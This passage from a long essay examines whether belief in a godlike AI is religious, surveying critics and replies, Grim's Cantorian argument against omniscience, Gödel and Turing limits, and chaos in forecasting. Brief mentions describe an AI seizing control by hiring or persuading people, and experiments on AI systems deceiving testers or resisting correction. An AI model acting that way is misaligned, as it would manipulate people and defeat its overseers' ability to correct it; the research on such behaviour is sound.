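Karataş and Cutright's evidence suggests that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which makes human advice somewhat less appealing. They also tested whether thoughts of God make AI seem godlike because both seem mysterious, but the data did not support this. Someone thinking about God could therefore accept a program's advice about a root canal without believing that the program knows about anything except dentistry.

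## Secular critics, and whether religious ancestry discredits a claim

Karataş and Cutright's participants did not seem to take AI for God, but several secular critics think that people who build or fear AI have come close to doing so. They complain that people who consider themselves hard-headed have adopted a faith without noticing, whereas the Vatican objects on behalf of a religion.

A critic who calls the idea of a godlike machine religious might mean that it resembles something in religion, that it came from religion, that people believe it for religious reasons, or that it is false. Each of these claims could be true without the others, but readers easily confuse them.

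### The critics

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a version of this argument in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He imagined people in funny robes coming to your door to tell you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You could take what he calls the inside view and examine their arguments, or take the outside view and notice the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way they speak in unison. He would trust the outside view even if he couldn't find a flaw in their arguments, because he knows from experience that he is easy to persuade.

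Cegłowski says that belief in superintelligence, seen from outside, is "Religion 2.0". In his account, it gives atheists the comforts of faith by letting them imagine that they will build God instead of finding him. The machine they imagine is omnipotent, omniscient and either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how well people program it. He also points to the cause's urgency and its need for money. He counts four ways the machine might make us immortal, including rebuilding the dead from other people's memories of them.

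Cegłowski also argues directly that intelligence does not guarantee control over others. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier, and that in the 1930s emus got the better of Australian soldiers with machine guns. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute, answers that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat, and that people are much easier than cats to persuade with words. This dispute is about what intelligence can do, and neither side's argument depends on religion.

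In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, lists five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover. They include the claims that intelligence can grow without limit and that enough of it would solve most of our problems. He finds no evidence for any of the five and concludes that the idea of a takeover is closer to a religious belief, or a myth. He compares its believers to islanders in Micronesia who prayed for the cargo planes of the Second World War to return.

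Kelly's best argument is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" may not mean anything. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet nobody thinks squirrels are cleverer than people. But even without a single scale of intelligence, one mind can be ahead of another on nearly every dimension that matters, as an adult is ahead of a toddler.

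Kelly also wrote that a general-purpose mind could not beat specialized ones and that AI's abilities were not growing exponentially, though he said he could be wrong. General-purpose models have since outperformed people and many specialized programs in one field after another. In any case, the word "myth" adds nothing to his argument, since it only describes a belief he had already judged to lack evidence.

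Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the strongest case that the idea came from religion. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: the writers felt alienated from the world, hoped for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give people purified bodies to live in it. Geraci finds the same features in Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both expect people to escape their failing bodies by copying their minds into machines, with the software copy taking the place of the purified body.

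Such parallels show only a resemblance, so Geraci's comparison with Japan is more useful. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes how Shinto priests there performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and how the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. If the apocalyptic story came simply from thinking hard about computers, it should appear wherever people do so, including Japan. The comparison suggests that religion helps shape the story, though Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion.

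Geraci also traces a story about how history ends, while omniscience comes from a different part of theology, the account of what God is like. His evidence could be decisive about the singularity without showing where the idea of an all-knowing machine came from. He does not say that the predictions are false. He studies their influence "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", and in a comment under an interview, TheoFantastique's *Robert Geraci*, he says that machines could in theory become persons.

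A belief might also be religious in the way people hold it. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* mentions Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who in 2012 called belief in the singularity fideistic, meaning that it depends on faith. They compared it with belief in miracles, because both concern weighty events that are distant in time and that the believer has not seen. Strict proof or good evidence could justify such a belief, but they found neither in the case for the singularity. They added that the singularity might still happen. They were not attacking religion, and pointed out that Leibniz and other orthodox Christians also rejected bare faith.

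Their standard of proof was too high. To show that human-level AI was not certain, they supposed that brains can compute things that no ordinary computer can. That supposition is consistent, so human-level AI is not certain, but people can prepare for something uncertain, such as rain, without acting on faith. Vinge replied that pure reason is little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Machines have since taken over more and more abilities that only humans had, as he expected.

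Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. AGI is a machine that could do most kinds of intellectual work. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its builders avoid accountability. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The criticism that these ideas are religious comes mainly from Torres. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, quotes Torres's description of "a new, secular religion", invented by atheists who missed the purpose and hope that traditional religion had given them.

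Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a "presumably all-knowing system such as AGI". The usual definitions of AGI don't require it to be all-knowing, but the recommendation doesn't depend on that description. Engineers will find it hard to test a system that attempts whatever anyone asks, however little it knows, because nobody can list the requests in advance.

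Hardly any of these critics say that the belief is false *because* it is religious. Ruby Thelot comes closest in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), which describes a plot shared by scripture and warnings about AI: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a paradise. Thelot infers from this likeness that the warnings should matter less to policymakers, and that they are mainly interesting for the old, buried fears behind them.

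| Critic | Resembles religion? | Came from religion? | Believed for religious reasons? | Therefore false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cegłowski | Yes | Not argued | Yes, it appeals to "religious instincts" | No, but a reason for suspicion |
| Kelly | Yes | Not argued | Believed without evidence | No, he calls it unlikely on other grounds |
| Geraci | Yes | Yes | Partly | Leaves this open |
| Bringsjord and colleagues | In how people believe it | Not argued | Yes, on faith | Expressly not |
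| Gebru and Torres | Yes, according to Torres | Mainly from eugenics | Yes, according to Torres | Not argued |
| Thelot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very nearly |

Thelot's plot also fits true stories. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists later found a hole over Antarctica, governments signed a treaty in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. The story has sinners, prophets and a rescue, but a government would have made a bad mistake if it had ignored the chemists because their warning sounded like the Book of Revelation.

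### Did the content pass down, or only the role?

Geraci's argument belongs to an older dispute about whether modern ideas are religious ones in disguise. The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is secularized salvation history. In his account, the ancient Greeks mostly saw events as cyclical, while Jews and Christians taught that history was heading toward a final redemption that would give it meaning. Later thinkers kept the belief that history was heading toward a good end but dropped God. In Marx, for example, the working class takes the role of the chosen people. Löwith thought this left modern thinkers in a weak position, because their confidence that history has a goal came from a faith they no longer held.

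Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularization" had once meant the seizure of church property, and Blumenberg pointed out that people who apply the word to ideas are in effect alleging a theft, so they should be able to identify what was stolen. He didn't think anyone could do this for the idea of progress. In Christian teaching, something outside history brings it to an end, whereas believers in progress expect more of what people are already doing. He also traced the idea to other sources, such as astronomers' discovery that they needed observations from many generations to correct their theories.

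Blumenberg did admit a connection between Christianity and the idea of progress. Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for. When they stopped accepting its answer, they kept asking the question, and progress was the nearest thing they had to an answer. He called this *reoccupation*, in which a new idea takes over the role of an old one without inheriting its content. The new idea often has to become broader to fill that role. In this case, people had to turn the modest claim that methods improve and knowledge accumulates into a theory of all human history.

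Löwith's thesis would make the all-knowing machine a secularized version of God's knowledge. This fits a few writers, such as Tipler, who compared his Omega Point's view of history with Aquinas's account of eternity and named his source. But Good arrived at his ultraintelligent machine by comparing machines with clever people. Aquinas's God knows the world because he causes it, and hardly anyone claims this about a computer. Without that claim, little of Aquinas's doctrine is left for the idea of an all-knowing machine to inherit.

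So Blumenberg's account fits most of the cases better, and it suggests where the exaggeration comes from. People once believed that somebody knew why things happened, what would happen next and what was in everyone's heart. Those who gave up the belief may still want somebody to know. An engineer's claim that a machine will outperform us at most tasks is too modest to satisfy them, so writers exaggerate it into a claim that the machine will know everything. This would explain how a hidden premise of omniscience gets into an argument that never needed one. But this is a guess about psychology, and the idea of reoccupation is so flexible that hardly any evidence could count against it.

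The singularity is an awkward case for Blumenberg. Vinge says we can't see past it, which makes it look a lot like an end that breaks into history from outside. Yet engineers would bring it about by doing more of what they do now, which is how Blumenberg described progress.

### When origins matter

Löwith and Blumenberg disagreed about where an idea came from. Concluding that an idea is false solely because of its origin is called the *genetic fallacy*. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe without a beginning, suspected that the theory attracted people because it sounded like Genesis. He may have been right about its appeal, but in 1965 two radio astronomers reported a faint glow of microwaves from every part of the sky, much as the theory implied, and most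 physicists accepted the theory.

Cegłowski gives another example of a mystical idea that turned out to be possible, though he doesn't draw that lesson himself. The alchemists wanted a philosopher's stone that would turn one metal into another, and they mixed their chemistry with a lot of mysticism. As he says, modern physicists can now do this. The gold they make is radioactive, and the same physics produced the atomic bomb.

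Origins do matter when a belief has no other support. If you read four o'clock on the kitchen clock and then learn that the clock stopped last week, you lose your reason for thinking it is four, but you don't gain a reason for thinking it isn't.

A claim's religious origins also matter when people treat others' belief in it as evidence. Most people can't check the technical arguments about AI, so they reasonably give some weight to the fact that many clever people find them convincing. How much weight they should give it depends on whether those people would have been convinced without the religious influence.

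Suppose you start with even odds that some claim about AI is true. Suppose also that experts would come to believe it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. You then learn that they do believe it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is true becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

Now suppose that the claim has religious appeal, so that experts would believe it with probability 0.6 even if it were false. The result is

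(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The experts' belief was strong evidence and is now very weak evidence, but it still raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.57. Religious appeal could push the probability below 0.5 only if experts were *more* likely to believe the claim when it was false than when it was true, which is a strange assumption.

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates for which somebody predicted the apocalypse. The list helps show that a number like 0.6 is realistic, because people have repeatedly expected the end of the world on poor evidence. It is less useful for estimating how often such predictions come true, because nobody would be left to compile the list if a prediction of human extinction had been right.

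Now suppose you examine an argument for the claim yourself, and that an argument like this is four times as likely to survive your scrutiny if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 0.57 is odds of 4 to 3. Multiplying by four gives odds of 16 to 3, or a probability of about 0.84. The factor of four doesn't depend on why the experts believed the claim, or on whether they had heard of it.

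Cegłowski has a good answer to this, that your scrutiny may not be independent. If you long for what religion offers, you may go easy on an argument that promises it. Bad arguments would then survive nearly as often as good ones, and the factor of four would shrink toward one. This is the most damage that religious appeal can do. Thinking harder can't rule it out, but you can ask people who dislike the conclusion to check the argument, or test one of its predictions. When Cegłowski spoke in 2016, he could fairly say that experiments couldn't test AI risk. Researchers now run experiments on whether AI systems deceive their testers or resist correction, and longing affects measurements less than it does reasoning.

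### Replies from the accused

MIRI argues that a useful objection works better against false claims than against true ones. If a clown tells you that 2 + 2 = 5, you can show that his claim implies 0 = 1, which you couldn't do if he had said 4. Calling him a clown would be equally accurate in both cases, so it doesn't help you judge the claim. Likewise, many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. MIRI grants that a cranky appearance is some evidence against an idea, but says it counts for little once you have heard the arguments.

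MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to the charge that believers credit intelligence with supernatural powers by saying that "almost supernatural" is a good description of humans from a chimpanzee's point of view. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* adds that Bostrom never claims his machine is omnipotent, and that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human powers are quite limited. These replies answer Cegłowski's list of divine attributes fairly well, but they are a weaker defense of writers who do describe an all-knowing machine.

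Brennan doesn't mind the religious label. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and Brennan supports religion if it means a community working together for a better world. Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about it more than people who don't, whatever their philosophy.

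Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, has no reason to be embarrassed by the accusation of religious ancestry. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), he agrees that the singularity is not in itself a religion and says that it is compatible with religious views. Much of this criticism relies on the assumption that religion is a poor source of ideas, and a religious origin discredits an idea only for people who already think so. Someone who believes that Aquinas was right about God might think better of a theory because it came from him.

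The charge applies to optimists as much as to people who warn of catastrophe. Geraci's main examples are Moravec and Kurzweil, who look forward to the machines. The novelist Cory Doctorow opened his interview with Kurzweil by wondering whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system (Doctorow, in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*). Torres and Gebru's label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Brennan says the two share a worldview in the way Republicans and Democrats would seem to a medieval peasant to share one. A reader who dismisses Yudkowsky's warning as religion should dismiss Kurzweil's and Andreessen's paradises on the same grounds.

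The belief that machines can't think also has religious ancestors. For centuries, Christians taught that thinking requires a soul, which no craftsman could put into a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose argues from mathematical logic and quantum physics that computers can't do everything a brain does, and Aquinas's belief in souls is no reason to reject that argument.

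## Whether any mind could know every truth

An all-knowing mind is impossible if the idea of one is contradictory, but not merely because the idea has religious origins. The philosopher Patrick Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, argued that the idea is contradictory, at least "within any logic we have". His argument is about truth, so if it works, it rules out both an all-knowing God and an all-knowing machine.

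### Three truths that turn out to be eight

Suppose somebody claims that there are only three truths:

- *a*: Snow is white.
- *b*: Seven is a prime number.
- *c*: Paris is in France.

You can pick from the list {a, b, c} in eight ways: nothing, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}, or all three. Mathematicians call these selections the *subsets* of the list. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, gets the same count from three pencils on his desk.

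Each subset of the three truths yields a truth. For example, *a* belongs to {a, b}, and *a* does not belong to {b, c}. That makes eight truths, all different because each is about a different subset, so the list of three was incomplete. If you add the eight to the list you have eleven, but eleven truths have 2^11, or 2,048, subsets, and each of those yields a truth too.

A finite list of truths is always incomplete. Whether an infinite list could be complete is harder to judge, because two infinite collections can be the same size even when one is only part of the other. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for instance, since you can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without running out of either. But in 1891 the German mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set, finite or infinite, has more subsets than members, so the two can't be paired this way.

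To see why, try to pair each member of a set with a subset so that no subset is left over. With the three truths, you might begin like this:

| Member | Its subset | Is the member in its subset? |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a, b} | Yes |
| b | {c} | No |
| c | the empty subset | No |

The members that got a "no" form the subset {b, c}. This subset cannot appear in the middle column, because it differs from the first subset there on whether *a* is a member, from the second on *b* and from the third on *c*.

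The same method finds a subset missing from any pairing, including infinite ones. Suppose some member *d* were paired with the subset of all "no" members. If *d* is in that subset, it is a "yes" and should not be there. If *d* is not in it, it is a "no" and should be. Both cases are contradictory, so the pairing must leave out this subset. This is a *diagonal argument*, which proves that a list is incomplete by constructing an item that differs from everything on it.

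Grim applies Cantor's theorem to truth:

1. Suppose that a set T contains every truth.
2. Each subset of T yields its own truth, such as whether *a* belongs to it.
3. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
5. So there are more truths than T contains, which contradicts the first line.

There is therefore no set of all truths. Grim adds that everything an omniscient being knew would form such a set, so there is no omniscient being either.

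Grim also uses his argument against a defense of Anselm. Gaunilo, a monk of Anselm's time, had mocked Anselm's reasoning from a greatest conceivable being by applying it to a greatest conceivable island. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga answered that islands have no maximum, since you can always add palm trees, but that knowledge does. If Grim is right, knowledge has no maximum either, because any body of knowledge leaves out some truth that a larger one could include.

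### What the argument assumes

In *Grim Variations*, Lampert and Waldrop give a version of the proof that doesn't use Cantor's theorem, which makes its assumptions easier to see. It assumes that a different truth corresponds to each set of truths, and that for any set, the members that meet a given condition also form a set.

Some philosophers identify a proposition with the range of possible situations in which it is true. Facts about which things belong to which sets hold in every possible situation, so on this view they are all the same truth, and step 2 fails. The drawback is that all mathematical truths, including "2 + 2 = 4" and Pythagoras's theorem, also become the same truth.

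Others would change set theory. Logicians already have to restrict it, because an unrestricted theory allows a set of all sets, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. The most widely used system excludes that set, but some alternatives keep it. In one of these, W. V. Quine's "New Foundations", Cantor's theorem does not hold. Grim objects that Quine's system gives up the general form of mathematical induction, the rule that a property holds of every whole number if it holds of zero and passes from each number to the next. Lembke replies that mathematicians haven't settled which system is best, so a proof within one of them doesn't show that a totality of truths is impossible.

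The most debated assumption, in Grim's last step, is that an omniscient being's knowledge would have to form a set.

### Plantinga's replies

Plantinga, a Christian, took this up in letters with Grim, published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993). He was willing to grant that there is no set of all truths, but he didn't see why God would need one. Anyone can understand "every proposition is either true or not true", although by Grim's reasoning there is no set of all propositions. Logicians call talk about "all" and "some" quantification, and Plantinga asked, "Why buy the dogma that quantification essentially involves sets?"

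The philosopher Richard Cartwright, whom Lembke quotes, makes a similar point about cookies. To talk about all the cookies in a jar, you need only the cookies, not a further object that has them as members. The usual definition of omniscience requires only that the being know each true proposition, and doesn't mention a set. This is the main reply to the argument, and Grim called it clearly the most plausible one.

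He still thought it failed, because he could run the argument without sets. He starts with any truths and pairs each with a property that some of them have. He then considers the property of being one of these truths and lacking the property paired with it. By the same reasoning as before, none of the truths can be paired with this property. So there are more such properties than truths he started with, and since each property yields a truth, he did not start with all the truths. In *Problems with Omniscience*, a later restatement, Grim concludes that it makes no difference whether truths are treated as one collection or as many separate things.

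Plantinga denied that the awkward property exists. The argument requires giving up either that rather obscure property or the idea that some propositions are about all propositions, and he found the idea much more obvious. He admitted that this answer had a drawback. Grim complained that Plantinga was deciding case by case which properties to reject, without a principle. If Plantinga said that the phrase picked out only a condition, not a property, Grim would count conditions instead.

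Plantinga then replied that Grim's argument undermines itself. Grim's conclusion seems to be that no proposition is about all propositions. But that conclusion is itself a proposition about all propositions, so if it were true, it would not exist. The argument also needs premises that are just as general, and they would not exist either.

Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and retreated to a more limited aim. He would assert nothing general himself, but whenever someone claimed to have found an omniscient being, he would show them that their claim led to "confusion and consternation". Plantinga answered that even an argument about one particular claim would rely on premises that make no sense unless some propositions are about all propositions. The exchange ended without agreement.

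Philosophers still disagree, and Grim's own view has shifted. Lembke quotes him as having the "gravest second thoughts" about the problem of self-reference. In 2008, he and Nicholas Rescher wrote that Cantor's theorem was not sufficient reason to call a totality of all truths impossible. But *Problems with Omniscience*, which cites that work, again calls the impossibility of omniscience inescapable, given elementary logic. It concedes that some new logic might allow a totality of truths, but only by giving up things like the rule that nothing is both true and false.

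Plantinga seems right that this problem is not specific to God. Grim agrees, but adds that a general problem is still a problem for theology. If we cannot legitimately speak of every truth, then, as Lembke points out, "all existing things exist" doesn't state anything, and neither does an atheist's claim that nothing whatever is omniscient. That is hard to believe. The argument therefore looks more like an unsolved paradox about the word "every" than a disproof of God or of an all-knowing machine.

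### Perfect logic is trouble enough

A believer worried by these problems might settle for restricted omniscience. Swinburne's God, for example, need not know what people will freely do. Lampert and Waldrop show that paradoxes very like Grim's arise for this God too.

The first example uses only trivial truths of the form "this is identical to itself". For any set of such truths, there is a further truth of the same form, that the set is identical to itself. So Grim's reasoning applies again, and there is no set of all self-identities. Leaving out truths about free choices doesn't help, because self-identities have nothing to do with free choices. But Grim's reasoning works for a class of truths only if truths about sets of them fall in the same class, so it doesn't threaten every restricted form of omniscience. For example, it doesn't rule out a waiter knowing every price on a menu, because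 a fact about a set of menu prices is not itself a price on the menu.

Their second example concerns belief, and it builds on a puzzle that Grim calls the Divine Liar:

> God does not believe that this sentence is true.

The sentence "God does not believe this sentence" poses a problem for omniscience. If it is true, God fails to believe a truth, and if it is false, he believes a falsehood. But a God with restricted omniscience doesn't have to know every truth, and this may be one he doesn't have to know. Some theologians also hold that certain propositions are neither true nor false, and they can say the same of this one.

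Lampert and Waldrop therefore use a different kind of sentence, named after the logician Haskell Curry. Their proof needs only a reasoner, R, that meets three conditions:

- R believes nothing false.
- R believes every logical truth, meaning anything that you can prove without making assumptions.
- The language in which people describe R's beliefs allows sentences that refer to themselves.

Now let B be the sentence "If R believes B, then 0 = 1". The proof takes six steps:

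1. If R believes B, then B is true, because R believes nothing false.
2. So if R believes B, then if R believes B, 0 = 1. This only replaces "B is true" with B itself.
3. So if R believes B, then 0 = 1. Stating the same condition twice adds nothing.
4. But step 3 *is* B. So B is true, and you have just proved it.
5. R believes whatever you can prove, so R believes B.
6. From steps 3 and 5, 0 = 1.

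Since 0 is not 1, no such reasoner exists. The proof doesn't depend on how much R knows about history, physics or the future, or assume that every sentence is either true or false. Lampert and Waldrop take no position on whether Grim's arguments succeed. They conclude that the problem comes from perfect logic as much as from total knowledge, so the paradoxes give no reason to prefer a God who knows less.

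Step 5 also assumes that R can prove its own freedom from error, because the proof of B relies on that freedom in step 1. Lampert and Waldrop build this assumption into their rules. Grim lists it as a separate condition in *Problems with Omniscience*, where he presents an older, related paradox called the Knower. Without this assumption there is no contradiction, because R can believe nothing false, fail to prove this about itself, and never come to believe B. But B is still true, by steps 1 to 4, so R has missed a truth.

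Another escape is to change how the language talks about belief. "R believes" could be a *predicate*, which applies to the name of a sentence, as "is long" does, or an *operator*, which attaches directly to a sentence, as "it is not the case that" does. B uses a predicate, because it contains its own name. With an operator, B would have to contain a full copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on, so you could never finish writing it.

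The logicians Richard Montague and Hilary Putnam recommended operators for a similar reason when treating "necessarily". But Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, showed that the paradox returns for operators if the language can use some sentences as codes for others. Other logicians had shown that predicates escape the paradox if the language restricts what they can express. So the paradox depends on how much the language can express, and avoiding it means keeping B out of the language. This works well for someone designing a formal language but helps less with English, in which anyone can write B.

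Designers of AI systems face the same choice. Bolander writes in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* that researchers have found predicates attractive because they let an artificial agent express stronger beliefs about its own beliefs. Predicates also make it easier for the agent's theory to contradict itself.

### What no computer can know

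A computer can't be totally omniscient, whether or not God could be. One reason is a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some truths of arithmetic can't be proved from it.

A simplified version shows how this applies to a machine. Suppose a program, M, prints statements of arithmetic and never prints a false one. Let G be the statement "M never prints G". If M printed G, G would be false, but M never prints a false statement. So M never prints G, which means that G is true but missing from M's output. Gödel showed how to write a sentence like G as an ordinary statement about whole numbers, by using numbers as codes for sentences.

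Adding G to M's axioms produces a new program with a missing truth of its own. Even with infinitely many added axioms, the result is still incomplete as long as a program can list them. Grim imagines a knower who has a vast stock of facts about biochemistry and physics as well as arithmetic, and concludes that "he already knows too much to know everything". The same limit applies if M is a neural network that has learned to guess well, since a neural network on a computer is also a program.

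The theorem poses little problem for God's omniscience. Grim suggests that theologians might even welcome it as a precise way of saying that God's mind doesn't work like a formal system. Unlike a computer, which has to reach its results in finitely many steps, a mind that could use infinitely many premises at once, for instance, might check every whole number and so know every truth of arithmetic. Grim adds, though, that similar theories dealing with infinite sets would still be incomplete.

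The mathematician Alan Turing found another limit in 1936. He showed that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, for every case. Suppose a program H could. You could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong about D either way.

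The halting problem has plenty of easy cases, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result beyond halting to other facts about what programs do. For example, no program can tell, for every other program, whether that program would ever delete a file.

Machines also miss truths that are more ordinary than contrived sentences like G. Brcic and Yampolskiy also cite a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's about strings of symbols. Some strings have a short recipe, such as "a million zeros", while a long record of coin tosses usually has none much shorter than the record. For any consistent system of axioms that a program can list, there is some length L such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its shortest recipe is longer than L, even though this is true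 of all but finitely many strings.

Gödel's and Turing's limits would apply even to a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, which is a simpler reason they can't be totally omniscient. A machine with a trillion bits of memory can't hold a typical number with a trillion decimal digits, because each digit takes more than three bits, so it can't know whether that number is prime. More memory would only move the problem to longer numbers. Tipler's computer at the end of time gets around this by letting its memory grow forever, but at every moment before the end it has taken only finitely many steps.

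As far as anyone has shown, human reasoning has similar gaps, though Penrose disagrees. These limits therefore don't imply that people would outdo the machine, which could miss all these truths and still be efficient relative to humanity.

AI systems have now proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but finding proofs faster doesn't overcome the limits that Gödel and Turing identified. A simple program could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each is a valid proof. Given enough time and memory, it would reach every theorem that follows from its axioms, including the ones that AI has proved, though it might not reach those before the sun burned out. A clever AI finds the same proofs enormously faster, but it can't derive the truths that Gödel's theorem is about, because the axioms don't imply them.

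Turing's result likewise rules out only a method that works for every case, so solving one case doesn't contradict it. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, and the proof shows that a program searching for a counterexample will never stop. An AI might settle a thousand questions like that in an afternoon without coming any closer to a method that settles all of them.

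Cantor conjectured that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all subsets of the whole numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute this conjecture, so no AI could settle it from those axioms, however intelligent it was. An AI might find a new axiom that mathematicians think worth accepting, but the enlarged system would still leave some statements undecidable.

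## Whether enough intelligence could predict the world

Gödel's and Turing's results rule out total omniscience for a computer, but they don't stop it from calculating the state of the world at a particular date. A machine that can never settle Cantor's conjecture might still be able to calculate where every atom will be next Tuesday. This Laplacean knowledge would require the exact present state of the world, its laws and an enormous amount of arithmetic.

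Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a research group, doubt that any machine could be omniscient. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, they imagine a mind with as much thinking power and memory as you like, bound only by the laws of physics, and find things it still couldn't predict in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Laplace's intellect starts with no errors, but a real one always starts with some because every real instrument gives a finite number of digits. The essay introduces a larger investigation, which includes a background report, *Chaos and Intrinsic Unpredictability*, on the varieties of chaos and how people have learned to deal with them.

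### Twelve bounces

The investigation's clearest example is the pinball game in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023). Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand near the top of a pinball table, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

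Suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets it where the surface slopes a little differently, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off by at least

L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. An atom is about 10^-10 m across, and 5^12 is about 244 million, so after 12 bounces an error as wide as an atom has grown to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the disk could miss it completely.

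Better measurement helps very little. The number of bounces before the error reaches a centimeter is

log(1 cm / starting error) / log 5

which is 11.4 for an atom-sized error and 15.7 for an error a thousand times smaller. The thousandfold improvement adds about four bounces, and each further bounce requires measurements five times better again.

Heninger argues that nobody could aim more finely than the width of an atom, even in principle, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing a thing's position more exactly means fixing its velocity less exactly. That limit is too pessimistic for anything as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, the principle allows a starting error of around 10^-17 m, ten million times smaller than an atom. But even that precision would extend the prediction only from about 12 bounces to about 22, and nobody could make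 a ball or a disk that smooth.

Chaos still leaves some things predictable. You may be unable to predict where a ball will be after 30 bounces and still know how often balls end up on the left. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but add that in messier ones the statistics can also drift unpredictably.

Machines are also good at forecasting simple chaotic systems. Gilpin (2023) tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 such systems, and the best methods gave accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time, and so by a factor of about 26 billion in two dozen. Forecasting that far ahead therefore requires almost perfect data, which is available in simulations but not in the outside world.

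### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when the average weather for that time of year is a better guide. The theoretical limit is slightly longer, and is commonly given as two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in whose early model of the atmosphere errors doubled every five days.

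The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a more disturbing proposal in 1969. In pinball, a better measurement always buys a little more foresight. Lorenz suggested that in a fluid with eddies of many sizes, there is a date beyond which no improvement in measurement would help, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them spread faster. Suppose an error takes a week to spread from medium-sized eddies to the largest, half a week to reach the medium ones from the next size down, and so on. Then

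1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 weeks

and even the smallest imaginable error ruins the forecast within a fortnight. Researchers still argue about how far the real atmosphere behaves like this.

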